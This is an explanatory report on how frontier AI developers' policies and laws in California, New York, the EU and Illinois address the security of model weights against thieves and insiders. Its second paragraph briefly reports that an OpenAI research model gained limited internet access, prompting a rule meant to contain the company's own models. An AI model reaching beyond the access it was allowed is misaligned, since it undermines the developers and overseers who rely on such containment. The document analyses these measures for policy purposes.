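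OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, lists security practices instead of using RAND levels. These include several layers of defence, restricted access and regular checks by outside auditors, and OpenAI requires them for any model that reaches its "High" level of capability. The framework does not specify whether the measures should withstand a criminal gang or a state.

After one of its research models gained limited internet access, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs with no live internet access. OpenAI introduced this rule to contain its own models, but it could also hinder a thief, who needs a route out too. The rule doesn't cover the copies that answer customers, since those have to send data to the outside world.

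| Developer and document | How it describes the protection | Main gap for an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy of May 2025 | Names the attackers it should stop | Excludes insiders with access to systems that process the weights |
| Anthropic, policy of July 2026 | A roadmap, risk reports and external reviews | No promise to stop if a goal is missed |
| Google DeepMind, framework of September 2025 | RAND levels for each dangerous capability | Recommendations, not guarantees |
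| OpenAI, framework of April 2025 | A list of security practices | No grade of attacker |

### What the law lets outsiders check

GovAI notes that policies like these became a model for legislation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, its cybersecurity practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

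The words "internal or external" mean a developer has to address insiders as well as hackers. But the law doesn't require any particular level of security, so a company could comply by describing modest measures against insiders, as long as it told the truth and did what it said. The clause also covers only weights, so a developer doesn't have to explain how it protects training methods, internal messages or meeting transcripts.

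California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A rival could steal a complete model and run it for years without the developer having to report the theft. Neither the OpenAI forum break-in nor Cathedral's would have qualified, because neither involved weights or injuries.

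New York lawmakers originally wanted to require more. The version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025 called for "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", including against sophisticated attackers. It also treated the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of weights as a reportable incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

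Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, much less time than California allows. The shorter deadline only helps with stolen weights, however, if the theft is an incident that the law covers.

European law is broader but vaguer. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. An accompanying voluntary code of practice fills in some detail. Developers who sign it must say which attackers, including insiders, their security is meant to stop.

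With these documents, an outsider can check whether a developer has a framework, which attackers it mentions and how the text has changed, but not whether two people really approve each request for the weights or how low the limit on outgoing data is. Developers have good reasons to keep some of this private, because a detailed description would also help a thief. California lets them remove passages from published documents to protect their security or trade secrets, if they explain why and keep the full text for five years.

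Employees can see more than outsiders, and the public learnt about the break-in at OpenAI's forum only because two people spoke to a newspaper anonymously. California now protects some whistleblowers who report a serious danger to public safety. The strongest protections cover staff whose job is to handle critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a weakness might be less protected.

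Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires them annually from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who only checks whether a developer follows its own framework could approve a weak defence that the company had described honestly. A more useful audit would test how close a skilled attacker could get to the weights starting from a stolen office login, much as Cathedral's agents started from ordinary business software.
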